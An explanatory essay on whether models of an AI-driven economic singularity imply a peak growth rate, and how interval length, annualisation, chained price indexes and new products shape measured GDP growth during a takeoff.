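# Whether a singularity implies a peak rate of economic growth, and how growth is measured during an AI takeoff

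## What a singularity, a growth rate and a peak are

Gross world product (GWP) is world GDP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. It now grows by roughly 3% a year. Economists have long asked how fast it would grow if machines could do nearly all the work that people do, including research. In some of their models, faster growth produces extra output, which speeds up growth further, and output becomes infinite at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

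Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally. He compares them to models in physics, where a singularity marks the point where the equations must stop describing the real system. If the acceleration has to stop somewhere, the economy should reach some fastest growth rate along the way. Whether we can find that rate from the model depends on a little mathematics, starting with what a growth rate is.

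### Growth rates and doubling times

Write Y for output and dY/dt for the speed at which it is rising. The instantaneous growth rate is the second divided by the first:

g = (dY/dt) / Y

The growth rate g is measured per year. If g stays constant, output grows exponentially. After t years it is Y = Y0·e^(gt), where Y0 is output at the start, and it doubles every 0.693/g years (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2).

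Statistical offices publish a slightly different measure, the percentage change in output between the start and end of an interval. Over one year at constant g, that change is e^g − 1. At today's rates the two numbers are nearly equal, but at high rates the published change is much larger than g, because output added early in the year itself grows during the rest of it.

| Instantaneous rate g, held constant (per year) | Growth over one year | Doubling time |
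|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 23 years |
| 0.26 | 30% | 2 years 8 months |
| 0.7 | 101% | just under 1 year |
| 2 | 639% | about 4 months |

The world economy now grows at a rate of roughly 0.03, or 3% a year. The 30% line matters because *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) made it the threshold for "explosive growth", about ten times the recent pace, and much of the later debate has kept it.

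The conversions hold only while g is constant. During a takeoff, the period in which AI moves the economy from its present growth rate to a much higher one, g keeps changing. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through a case in which AI software improves itself. The software's quality initially grows at 0.154 per month, which by the formula means a doubling every 4.5 months. The first doubling takes only 3.94 months because growth speeds up along the way. The length of the interval over which growth is measured also matters, especially when change is fast.

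### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Output Y grows exponentially when dY/dt = kY, where k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, k, which stays the same even if the economy becomes a thousand times richer. Output eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

Hyperbolic growth needs one change:

dY/dt = kY^(1+b), with b greater than 0

Now the growth rate is kY^b, so a bigger economy grows faster. (The usual economic reason is that more output pays for more research, which raises output again.) The solution is

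Y = Y0·(1 − t/T)^(−1/b), where T = 1/(b·k·Y0^b)

When t reaches T the bracket is zero and output is infinite. T is the singularity. Along the way the growth rate is

g = 1/(b(T − t))

This last formula depends only on b and the time remaining, not on k or the starting level. If b = 1, growth is 0.1 per year, or 10%, ten years before T. It is 20% five years before, 100% one year before, and 1,200% one month before. (These are instantaneous rates, so the growth over a whole year would be larger.) Each doubling also takes half as long as the one before. With ten years to go, the next doubling takes five years, the one after it two and a half years, and the one after that fifteen months, so infinitely many fit into the decade.

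The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a version of this in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose AIs take over the research that doubles computer speed, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, six months for the one after that, and so on. By the end of the fourth year, they have finished an infinite number of doublings.

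In *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, k sets only the time scale. If all of history ran a thousand times faster, k would change but b would not. The exponent b measures how strongly growth responds to size. The essay's example assumes a growth rate of 0.1% a year in the year 1, which puts the singularity 1,000/b years later. With b = 1, it would have arrived around the year 1000. Since it didn't, the essay describes values of b above 1 as hard to defend and leans towards 0.5, the figure the researcher David Roodman obtained by fitting a curve of this type to historical GWP.

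If an economy is on a hyperbola and growing at rate g, the time left before the singularity is 1/(b·g). With b = 0.39 and a starting rate of 0.154 per month, Li and colleagues calculate that their software reaches its singularity in 16.65 months, a number they offer as an illustration and expressly not as a forecast. For the world economy, growing at 0.03 per year, the same formula gives 33 years if b = 1 and 67 years if b = 0.5. These estimates hold only if the economy is on a hyperbola, and Davidson points out that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2% a year since about 1900, as it would on an exponential.

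### Other things that people call a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus uses "singularity" more loosely. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he describes it as a boundary that the economy crosses because of information technology and AI, after which growth rises rapidly as improvements spread from one part of the economy to the next. He dates the crossing to when growth passes 20% a year.

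In his model, output is finite at every date. Production uses labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves at a steady rate. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. If it is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production and growth accelerates, but if it is below 1, the scarce input (labour) holds output back. In his simulation the elasticity is 1.25, information capital improves by 10% a year, and growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output follows an exponential of an exponential.

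In their research survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek call it a Type I explosion when the growth rate rises without bound, as in Nordhaus's simulation, and a Type II explosion when output becomes infinite at a finite date, as with the hyperbola. The distinction goes back to Aghion, Jones and Jones.

Some uses of "singularity" don't require growth to become infinite or to peak and then fall. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) associates a "technological singularity" with at least a tenfold increase in the growth rate, which in the paper's model can happen only if machines take over production completely. An economy could meet this condition by moving from 3% to 30% growth a year and then staying at 30% forever.

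In the popular sense, the singularity is the point where AI exceeds human understanding or control. Nordhaus traces this sense to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection, published in 1958, of a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress approaching a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" of 1965, in which machines design better machines and leave human intelligence far behind, is a similar idea. Because this sense concerns who or what is in charge, such a singularity could occur in an economy growing at 5%.

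Even in the mathematical sense of a singularity, it matters which quantity goes to infinity. In many AI models, that quantity is technology or software efficiency rather than output. Ord gives the example of a machine's average time between failures, which goes to infinity if the machine's reliability reaches 100%. That would be impressive but not physically impossible. One measure can therefore go to infinity while another, possibly GWP, stays finite.

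### Whether growth has a maximum, and what would fix it

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether growth has a maximum, whether anyone can compute the value of that maximum if it exists, and whether that value can be derived from the singularity.

Taken literally, a singularity has no maximum growth rate. Under the formula g = 1/(b(T − t)), growth exceeds any proposed peak at some point before T. If b = 1, growth reaches 10 per year about five weeks before T and 1,000 per year about nine hours before T.

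Even if infinite output is impossible, which rules out a singularity, the growth rate may still have no maximum. Ord imagines a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continues, the curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months. The curve is finite at every date, but its growth rate never stops rising. In Li and colleagues' delayed-feedback model, any fixed delay between an improvement and its use, however short, rules out a singularity, yet growth still accelerates without end.

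For a peak, something has to end the acceleration. The familiar picture is the S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off at a ceiling K. Its textbook version, the logistic equation dY/dt = kY(1 − Y/K), turns out to be a poor guide, because its growth rate is k(1 − Y/K), and that falls from the very first day. A peak in the middle requires a start that speeds up as well as an end that slows down. Ord's recipe is to take an accelerating equation and subtract a damping term that begins small and eventually dominates. The simplest case is a hyperbola with a ceiling:

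dY/dt = kY^(1+b)·(1 − Y/K)

With b = 1, the growth rate is kY(1 − Y/K). It rises until output Y reaches half the ceiling K, where it peaks at kK/4, and then falls to zero.

The peak growth rate depends on K, the ceiling on output. Suppose two economies obey this equation and both start out growing at about 3% a year. In the first, the ceiling is 100 times today's output, and growth peaks at 0.75 per year, a doubling in eleven months. In the second, the ceiling is 10,000 times today's output, and growth peaks at 75 per year, a doubling in a little over three days. After twenty-five years the first is growing at 11% a year and the second at 12%, so an economist living through those years would struggle to tell them apart. The same hyperbola fits both, with a singularity 33 years from the start, so the peak can't be inferred from the date of the singularity.

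A ceiling on output is a level limit, which bounds how large output can become, whereas a rate limit bounds how fast output can rise. Ord thinks the most likely rate limit is a minimum generation time, the time that one round of the feedback loop takes. A round might be an AI system designing its successor or a factory building another factory. Suppose each round doubles capability and no round can take less than six months. The growth rate then climbs towards 1.39 per year and stays near there until a level limit brings it down, so it forms a plateau instead of a sharp peak. One can compute this maximum from the minimum length of a round and the gain per round, without using T.

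Hyperbolic growth has already failed as a forecast of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve with b = 1 to two thousand years of population data and obtained a singularity on Friday, 13 November 2026. One month before that date, their formula gives a population growth rate of 12 per year, with the population doubling within the next two weeks. As IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts, the curve did better than many demographers' projections through the 1970s and 1980s, but population began to fall behind it around 1993. Population fell behind because the global birth rate dropped, and that rate is now a little under half its 1960 level. Population growth did have a maximum, but nobody could have worked it out from the equation, which didn't include family size.

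The disagreement about AI and growth is largely about what plays the role of family size. Davidson argues that AI able to replace human labour would restart the old feedback between output and ideas, so that growth would keep accelerating until some limit outside the model stopped it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, a pace set by how quickly machines can build more machines. These two positions differ mainly over technology. An economy that runs on capital alone grows at a constant rate if its technology stands still and at a rising rate if its technology improves (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*). In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that the tasks that improve slowest are weak links that hold back everything that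 depends on them and keep growth low for a long time.

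## How the length of the interval changes the measured growth rate

A forecast that economic growth will peak at 25% is incomplete without the interval over which growth is measured. The figure could refer to the fastest single year, the fastest quarter scaled up to a year, or the yearly average over the fastest decade. These measures are equal in an economy that grows steadily at 3%, but they can differ by orders of magnitude when growth is accelerating. Whether a takeoff counts as explosive can therefore depend on which one is used.

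### Why an average can't exceed the peak

Output at the end of an interval depends on the whole path of the instantaneous growth rate g along the way. If output is Y1 at the start of the interval and Y2 at the end, then

ln(Y2/Y1) = ∫ g dt, taken over the interval

The logarithm of the growth factor over an interval is the area under the graph of g, the instantaneous growth rate. Dividing that area by the length of the interval gives the average growth rate, which can't exceed the highest instantaneous rate within the interval. The two are equal only if the economy grew at its highest rate throughout.

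The average growth rate over any two-year period lies between the rates of its two individual years. The fastest two years in history therefore can't have a higher average rate than the fastest single year, and the fastest year can't have a higher annualized rate than the fastest month.

Suppose an economy's output is flat, grows at g = 10 per year for 0.2 years (about ten weeks), and then is flat again. The area under the graph of g over time is 10 × 0.2 = 2, so output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.39. The measured growth rate depends on how much of the flat periods the interval includes.

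| Interval containing the burst | Average g (per year) | Growth factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| The burst alone, 0.2 years | 10 | 22,026 |
| One quarter | 8 | 2,981 |
| One year | 2 | 7.39 (growth of 639%) |
| Four years | 0.5 | 1.65 (growth of 65%) |
| Ten years | 0.2 | 1.22 (growth of 22%) |

The top row shows the growth that would have occurred if the burst had lasted a full year. The rate in the bottom row is below the 30% threshold for explosive growth, so a historian with one estimate of output per decade would not see an explosion, even though output rose more than sevenfold in ten weeks.

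Annual figures can also hide short bursts of growth. An economy that grows at an instantaneous rate of 2 per year for one month, and is otherwise flat, gains only 18%. Sustained for a year, that rate would produce growth of 639%, but no year in the economy's history shows even 30%. A measured growth figure therefore gives a lower bound on the peak instantaneous rate but no upper bound. If output doubled over some year, g must have reached at least 0.69 per year at some point, and it may have been far higher for a few hours.

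Always using the shortest available interval doesn't avoid the problem, because short intervals pick up routine swings in output. If a country produces twice as much on Monday as on Sunday, growth between the two days runs at 253 per year, and this happens every week. A useful interval has to be long enough to smooth out weekends, harvests and holidays, but short enough to detect the takeoff. A quarter or a year does both in today's economy, but it's not obvious that any interval would for a takeoff that is over in ten weeks.

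### Annual GDP is a total for the calendar year

The table compares output at two moments, whereas official annual growth is the change from one year's total output to the next year's. Open Philanthropy, the funder that published Davidson's study, explains that annual GDP is the sum of output over the whole year.

The peak annual growth rate measured for the ten-week burst therefore depends on when the burst begins. Suppose output runs at 1 per year beforehand and 7.39 per year afterwards. If the burst begins on 1 January, that year's total is 6.55, so growth is 555%. Growth is another 13% in the following year, although output stays constant throughout it. If the burst begins in early August, the first year's total is only 2.72, because output ran at the old level for seven months. Growth is then 172% in that year and 172% in the next.

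Totals can even make a singularity look modest. Suppose output follows

Y = (T − t)^(−1/2)

This is the hyperbolic path with b = 2. Suppose T, the date of the singularity, falls at the end of 31 December. Each year's total is the area under the curve over that year. The totals for the last three years before T are 2(√3 − √2) = 0.64, 2(√2 − 1) = 0.83 and 2. Annual growth is therefore about 30% in the second of these years and 141% in the third.

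So an economy can reach infinite output in a year when its statistical office correctly reports that GDP rose by 141%. The year's total output stays finite because output is very high for such a short time. The last three months supply half of that total. The last day supplies about 5%, although output starts that day at 19 times its level at the beginning of the year.

Whether the final total is finite depends on b. With u for the time left before T, output is proportional to u^(−1/b), and the last year's total is

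∫ u^(−1/b) du, taken from 0 to 1

This equals b/(b − 1) if b is greater than 1 and is infinite if b is 1 or less. With b = 0.5, Roodman's estimate, the last annual figure would be infinite. With b above 1, the growth factor for the final year works out at

1 / (2^(1 − 1/b) − 1)

That is growth of 285% for b = 1.5, 141% for b = 2 and 70% for b = 3. The year's growth is lower for larger b, even though a larger b means a stronger feedback. With a strong feedback, the economy stays closer to flat until the very end, and the final surge is too brief to add much to the year's total.

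The 141% figure for the b = 2 economy depends on where T falls in the calendar year, so it isn't the economy's peak growth rate. If T falls at the end of March instead of the end of December, the last complete calendar year shows growth of 62%. The figure also isn't specific to years, because a hyperbola has the same shape at every scale. When T falls at the end of a quarter, the total for the last quarter is 141% above the total for the quarter before, and the same holds for the last month and the last day. Annualized, 141% growth in a quarter is a 34-fold increase, and 141% growth in a month is a 39,000-fold increase. The measured annualized peak therefore rises without limit as the interval gets shorter.

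### How statistical offices report a year's growth

Statistical offices already publish several growth rates for the same year. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, reports most quarterly changes "at annual rates". It divides one quarter's GDP by the previous quarter's and raises the result to the fourth power, which shows how much the economy would grow if it kept up that pace for four quarters. In the BEA's worked example, real GDP rose from $10,493.1 billion in the third quarter of 2003 to $10,597.1 billion in the fourth. The ratio is 1.0099, a rise of 1.0% in the quarter and 4.0% at an annual rate.

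BEA annualises growth rates so that readers can easily compare a quarter with a year, but not when it expects the result to mislead. It reports changes in corporate profits, which are volatile, at quarterly rates. It reports changes in monthly series such as personal income at monthly rates, because raising a monthly change to the twelfth power would exaggerate it too much.

Annualising magnified the sharp swings in GDP during the pandemic. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020) put growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 33.1%, which is above the threshold for explosive growth. The quarter before, GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 31.4%. Without annualising, the third-quarter rise was 7.4%, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Q3 GDP Shows Big Jump, but Economy Remains below Pre-Pandemic Levels* (2020). GDP was still some $700 billion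 smaller than at the end of 2019, though the two annualised rates might suggest that the economy had recovered. The American Institute for Economic Research calculated that output was down 2.9% over the four quarters.

BEA also gives two figures for the year as a whole. One compares total GDP in 2020 with total GDP in 2019. The other compares the fourth quarter of 2020 with the fourth quarter of 2019, so it doesn't depend on the quarters in between. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry, and Corporate Profits* (2021) has all three measures, and the same three can be calculated for the b = 2 path in the year that ends at T.

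| Measure | United States, 2020 | Path with b = 2, last year before T |
|---|---|---|
| Year's total against the previous year's total | −3.5% | +141% |
| Fourth quarter against the fourth quarter a year earlier | −2.4% | +324% |
| Fastest quarter, at an annual rate | +33.4% | +3,297% |

The US annual total fell by more than fourth-quarter output did because it includes the spring collapse, from which the economy had partly recovered by December. On the accelerating path, the annual total also lags because it includes the slow months at the start of the year. Annual totals are the most conservative of the three measures during a takeoff and would be the last to show it.

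Later revisions changed these numbers, but the gaps between them remain. By 2023 BEA had raised the third-quarter figure, the fastest of the rebound, to an annual rate of 35.3%. BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) reports that GDP fell by 2.2% in 2020 and rose by 6.1% in 2021, the best calendar year of the rebound.

Annualising also magnifies errors, especially when the economy is growing fast. If the true rise in the third quarter of 2020 had been 8.4% instead of 7.4%, the annual rate would have been 38% instead of 33%, so an error of one percentage point becomes an error of five points. On the b = 2 path, where the economy grows 141% in the last quarter, the same error becomes about 57 points.

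### Thresholds for explosive growth

Davidson, who sets the threshold for explosive growth at 30% a year, studied the subject because his colleague Ajeya Cotra had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to roughly 20–30% a year. An economy growing at 25% a year would multiply its output about ninefold in a decade and meet Cotra's definition every year, but its growth would stay below Davidson's threshold.

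A threshold based only on the growth rate also counts recoveries. The third quarter of 2020 exceeds 30% only when its growth is annualised, but recovery from a bad enough disaster could produce 30% growth over a full year. If a war cut GWP from 100 to 60 and it recovered to 85 the next year, growth that year would be 42%, even though the world would still be poorer than before the war.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), of the research institute Epoch AI, close this gap in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They count growth as explosive when a year's GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any previous year. In the war example, GWP would have to pass 130, so rebuilding doesn't count. For an economy that never shrinks, the same years count as explosive under their definition and Davidson's.

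They also define output as what statistical agencies would measure under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies, with new products included and with "adequate sampling intervals". The length of the interval matters to anyone who expects a fast takeoff, but the definition doesn't specify it. If output jumps by 40% at the end of June and then stays level, the calendar-year totals rise by 20% and then by 17%, and neither year qualifies under either definition. A twelve-month total starting in July would rise by 40% and easily qualify.

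### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a different kind of threshold in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), based on how growth speeds up. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%, so a slow takeoff includes a period of growth that is very fast by historical standards before output first doubles in a year.

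*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* requires the four-year doubling to end before the one-year doubling starts. If the four-year interval only had to finish by the end of the one-year doubling, every growing economy would pass the test, because the four years ending on that date include the one-year doubling.

Whether a hyperbolic economy passes depends on b alone. Output is proportional to u^(−1/b), where u is again the time left before T. For output to double, u has to shrink by a factor of 2^b. So each doubling takes 2^b times less time than the one before it. The doubling that ends just as the first one-year doubling begins must have taken 2^b years, and every earlier doubling took longer. The economy passes if 2^b is at most 4, which means

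b ≤ 2

When b = 1, the doubling before the one-year doubling takes two years, so the economy passes the test comfortably. It fails when b = 3, because that earlier doubling takes eight years. When b = 2, successive doublings take four years, one year and three months, which puts the economy exactly on the boundary. The version of the test that uses eight-year and two-year doublings gives the same condition, because only the ratio of the two lengths matters.

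An economy can pass the test, and so count as "slow", yet still change beyond recognition within a few years. At the start of its first one-year doubling, a hyperbola with b = 1 is two years from its singularity, and one with b = 0.5 is 3.4 years away. The test separates economies whose growth figures give some warning from those whose figures give little.

The test also can't classify some of the futures under dispute. If growth rises to 50% a year and stays there, output doubles about every 20 months. It then doubles within four years but never within one, so there is no order to check. The test doesn't measure the peak growth rate either. Two economies with the same history up to their first one-year doubling get the same result, even if growth stops rising there in one and keeps rising in the other until output doubles every week.

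### Historical precedents

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checks whether past accelerations of growth all passed the test. If they did, failing it would be unprecedented. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took estimates of historical GWP from Wikipedia, which draws mostly on a dataset that the economist J. Bradford DeLong compiled in 1998. For each date, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long and ended before the later one began.

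They found two exceptions. GWP doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, with no record of an earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. Agriculture began during this longer period, around 9000 BC.

All later accelerations, including the Industrial Revolution, passed. A hyperbola with b = 0.5 fits this part of the record, since each of its doublings is only about 1.4 times faster than the last. The closest case to an exception came after AD 1300, when output doubled in 300 years without having doubled in the preceding 1,200. It doesn't count as one because output had doubled earlier, within the 1,200 years ending in AD 1200. AI Impacts also notes that GWP had declined between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later rise was a recovery. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition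 is meant to remove this complication.

The two exceptions are doubtful evidence. Nobody measured output in 4000 BC, and the estimates are guesses spaced centuries or millennia apart, too coarse to time a doubling precisely. For the earlier case, the researchers had to extrapolate. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling needed $1.8 billion, so at that pace it would have taken about 45,000 years. In May 2020 they also added a warning that the spreadsheet behind the check was "temporarily wrong", and the warning was still there after the last update that September. Still, the exceptions show that the historical record as we have it includes sharp breaks in growth. If the estimates are roughly right, the best example is the arrival of farming, which was a new way of producing things, as AI would be.

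### Why gradual progress in AI could still fail the test

Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody should build it first. That version would already transform the economy and make it grow almost as fast as the powerful AI would. If so, the growth figures should climb through the intermediate rates.

But steady progress in AI doesn't guarantee a steady rise in GWP. Suppose human output stays constant at 100, AI output grows tenfold every year, and GWP is the sum of the two. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output reaches 12.5, because GWP then goes from 112.5 to 225. Four years before that, AI output was about 0.001 and GWP was about 100. GWP has grown by only 12.5% in those four years, so the economy fails the test even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout. GWP grew so little because AI was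 too small a part of it.

The result changes if AI output grows more slowly. If it triples each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output equals human output, and total output goes from 200 to 400. Total output has risen by 98% over the preceding four years, so even slight growth in human output would bring the rise to 100% and pass the test. The dividing line between passing and failing is therefore close to a tripling of AI output each year. If AI output only doubles each year, world output never doubles in a single year, so the test has no result.

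The simple sum leaves out how people and AI systems make each other more productive. Where they do, AI raises output while its own share is still small, so growth picks up earlier and a four-year doubling becomes more likely. In some jobs, though, partial automation may add little because the large savings come only when the last human step in a process disappears. People who agree about how fast AI is improving can disagree about the test for this reason alone.

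To pass the test, AI systems that can double world output in four years but not in one must also be in wide use for at least a few years. Firms need time to adopt them, and laboratories keep working in the meantime. If much stronger systems follow within two years, the weaker ones may never spread far enough to double world output, even if each model improved smoothly on the last. The same economy might pass with slower research or faster adoption, so a failed test is weak evidence of a sudden leap in the technology.

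## What real GDP records when prices and products change quickly

The calculations so far have treated output as a single quantity. A real economy makes millions of products, and no physical unit covers both haircuts and computer chips, so statisticians use prices to combine them. The choice of prices matters little while prices and products change slowly. During an AI takeoff, statisticians could report growth of either 7% or 47% for the same year, depending on which prices they use.

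### How statisticians combine products

BEA's *Estimating Methods*, a chapter of the agency's handbook on the US accounts, uses fruit to illustrate the problem. In the first year people buy 10 apples at $0.20 and 30 oranges at $0.10, for a total of $5. In the second year they buy 20 apples at $0.25 and 20 oranges at $0.20, for a total of $9. Spending has risen by 80%, but much of that is inflation. Statisticians measure the growth in real output by valuing both years' fruit at the same prices. At first-year prices the second year's fruit is worth $6, so output grew by 20%. At second-year prices the first year's fruit is worth $8.50, so output grew by 5.9%.

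Economists call the first calculation a Laspeyres index and the second a Paasche index. They differ because an apple cost twice as much as an orange in the first year but only a quarter more in the second, so first-year prices give more weight to the doubling in apples. Since 1996 BEA has taken the geometric mean of the two, known as the Fisher index:

√(1.200 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7%

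BEA calculates this index for each pair of neighbouring years and multiplies the results, which it calls chaining. Growth between 2014 and 2015 therefore depends only on the prices of those two years. Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of one base year. It moved the base year forward about every five years, which changed the whole history of measured growth. The IMF also prefers chained Fisher indexes for GDP in its guidance.

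### A tenfold rise in AI services

When prices and quantities change only slightly between one measurement and the next, chaining comes down to a simple rule:

g = σ1·g1 + σ2·g2 + … + σn·gn

Each σ is a product's share of total spending, and each g on the right is the growth rate of its quantity. Real growth is the average of these growth rates, weighted by spending share. A product with 20% of spending whose quantity rises by 1% adds 0.2 percentage points to real growth.

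Suppose that AI services have 5% of spending and grow tenfold in a year, while everything else grows by 2%. Suppose also that their price falls just fast enough to keep their share at 5%. A steady tenfold rise is an instantaneous rate of ln 10, or 2.30 per year, and a 2% rise is a rate of 0.0198. So

g = 0.05 × 2.30 + 0.95 × 0.0198 = 0.134

Over the year, output grows by 14%, and AI services account for most of it.

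The official figure could be far from 14%, because the rule assumes small changes and the price of AI services falls by about 90% during the year. Output grows by 47% at the old prices and by 7% at the new prices. BEA's annual Fisher index would give 25%. Many European statistical offices instead chain Laspeyres indexes, which use the previous year's prices, and they would publish 47% for the same economy. Fisher indexes chained every quarter would give 15%, but BEA adjusts its quarterly indexes to agree with the annual ones.

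Using fixed base-year prices gives much more extreme results. In the table below, AI services grow tenfold in each of three years and keep their 5% share.

| Method | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Output after three years (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of the starting year throughout | 47% | 308% | 752% | 5,101 |
| Annual Fisher indexes, chained | 25% | 25% | 25% | 196 |
| Share-weighted rule | 14% | 14% | 14% | 149 |
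| Prices of the third year throughout | 2% | 2% | 7% | 112 |

With starting-year prices, measured growth climbs towards 900% a year, because each unit of AI service is still counted at its original price long after it has become nearly worthless. Jess Riedel makes the same point about transistors in a comment on *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025). On Riedel's rough figures, a transistor cost $1,000 in 1949 and factories now make almost 10^21 a year. At 1949 prices, one year's transistors alone would be worth some ten billion times today's gross world product.

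John Wentworth's *What do GDP growth curves really mean* argues that real GDP could look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because it would be calculated with prices from after the jump. Commenters pointed out that statistical offices chain their indexes. The table's last row is close to the case he describes, while both chained measures show a clear acceleration.

But chained GDP wouldn't jump much if the share of spending that goes to AI collapsed. The share falls if the price has to drop by more than 90% before buyers will take ten times as much. Suppose it falls from 5% to 1%. Using the average share of 3%, the rule gives growth of about 9%, and a second tenfold rise at a share of 1% gives only 4%. If the share instead climbs from 5% to 20%, growth is about 36%, which passes the threshold for explosive growth. Forecasting GDP from AI output therefore requires an assumption about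 how much people will spend on AI.

### How new products can slow measured growth

Because real growth is an average, it can fall when people gain something new to buy. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and performances grow by 1% a year. People can enjoy only so much food, so their spending shifts towards music, and measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%. Real GDP ends up lower than if nobody had invented the quartet, even though people have just as much food and music as well.

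Real GDP tracks living standards reliably only if everyone has the same tastes and the rich divide their spending in the same proportions as the poor. Otherwise, it also depends on the order of events. For example, if quartets appeared in an economy that produced only food and then disappeared, the economy would again produce only food, but its real GDP would be lower than if quartets had never existed.

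Trammell's 2025 post applies this to full automation. Output of a single product grows by 2% a year until automation arrives. Automation then raises productivity by 30% a year and makes a second product possible. People want no more of the first product by then, so all the extra capacity goes into the second. After 14 years, the first product accounts for only 1/67 of spending. Its output then starts to double every year, while productivity in the second stops improving, so GDP grows by 100%/67, or 1.5% a year. The second product makes people much better off, but GDP growth peaks at 30% with it and would have reached 100% without it.

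Riedel replied that this is the familiar drag from slow-growing products, and that it depends on people's preferences rather than on anything special about automation. Trammell accepted that the mechanism is basically the same, but he expects technology that automates existing production to bring new products too. He would be surprised if the new products cancelled out the whole boost from automation, and those that grow faster than average would add to the boost.

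His 2026 essay describes an economy in which GDP has no singularity even though every product does. Products form an endless line, and productivity in making product n is 1/(n − t), which becomes infinite when the time t reaches n. No single product can provide unlimited satisfaction. As each product approaches its singularity, it becomes so cheap that people spend almost nothing on it, and they shift their spending to products further along the line.

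When a product has time i left before its singularity, people buy the quantity −ln i of it. Its share of spending is then proportional to −4i·ln i, and its growth rate is −1/(i·ln i). Multiplying the share by the growth rate gives 4 for every value of i. People spend money only on products with less than one unit of time left, so adding up these products' contributions gives GDP growth of 4 per year on every date. The 4 comes from the budget Trammell assumed, but the growth rate would be constant with other budgets too. In such an economy, the peak growth rate of GDP cannot be inferred from the date of a product's singularity or from the product's growth rate before then.

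Horii (2025) finds that new products can also sustain measured growth. In his model, a constant number of new products arrive each year, and their prices and quantities follow a typical life cycle. Real GDP grows at a positive rate in the long run, even though quantity, quality and variety don't grow exponentially. So the steady growth of rich countries since 1900 doesn't prove that their technology has improved exponentially.

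Trammell gives even odds that growth peaks at no more than ten times its current rate. He counts a rate as the peak only if it lasts while output grows roughly tenfold, which excludes brief bursts. He sees about a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural resources or human contact, permanently holds growth to no more than about ten times today's rate. If everything is automated and nothing limits growth this way, the middle half of his distribution for the peak runs from ten to a trillion times today's rate.

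### Quality, free services and profits that move

BEA can't count units for most products, so it divides spending by a price index. Any error in the index causes an error in measured real growth. The usual index follows the price of an identical item, which works poorly when products keep improving. For some products, such as computers, statisticians have estimated how much buyers pay for each characteristic and removed the part of the price change that comes from better quality.

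For AI, measured growth depends mostly on this quality adjustment. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output grew by roughly 2,600% a year, a 27-fold rise. Better algorithms contributed most, ahead of more data centres and more efficient hardware. The paper also reports that spending on AI computing rose by a little over 140% a year and raw computing capacity by more than 200%. Without the quality adjustment, output would appear to roughly triple each year.

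At $250 billion, AI is about 0.8% of US GDP. By the share-weighted rule, a 27-fold rise in AI output would add 2.7 percentage points to GDP growth, about as much as the whole economy grows in a normal year. This overstates what should appear in GDP, because GDP counts only final products. AI services bought by a law firm are a cost of producing legal work, so GDP rises only if the firm produces more or better work. The 27-fold figure also depends on a judgement that a more efficient algorithm counts as proportionately more output.

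National accounts don't yet isolate the AI sector. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, makes AI a separate type of software (Coyle and Poquiz), but countries still have to collect the data and agree on what counts as AI. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026) sets out several competing official definitions, and the US Census Bureau's broad definition includes speech recognition and predictive analytics.

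Imports make it harder to tell how much AI spending adds to GDP. Ovide (2026) reports in *Economists debate AI's impact on US GDP growth* that some economists credit AI spending with half or more of US growth in 2025, while others think it contributed very little. Much of the money went on foreign chips and equipment. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $40 million.

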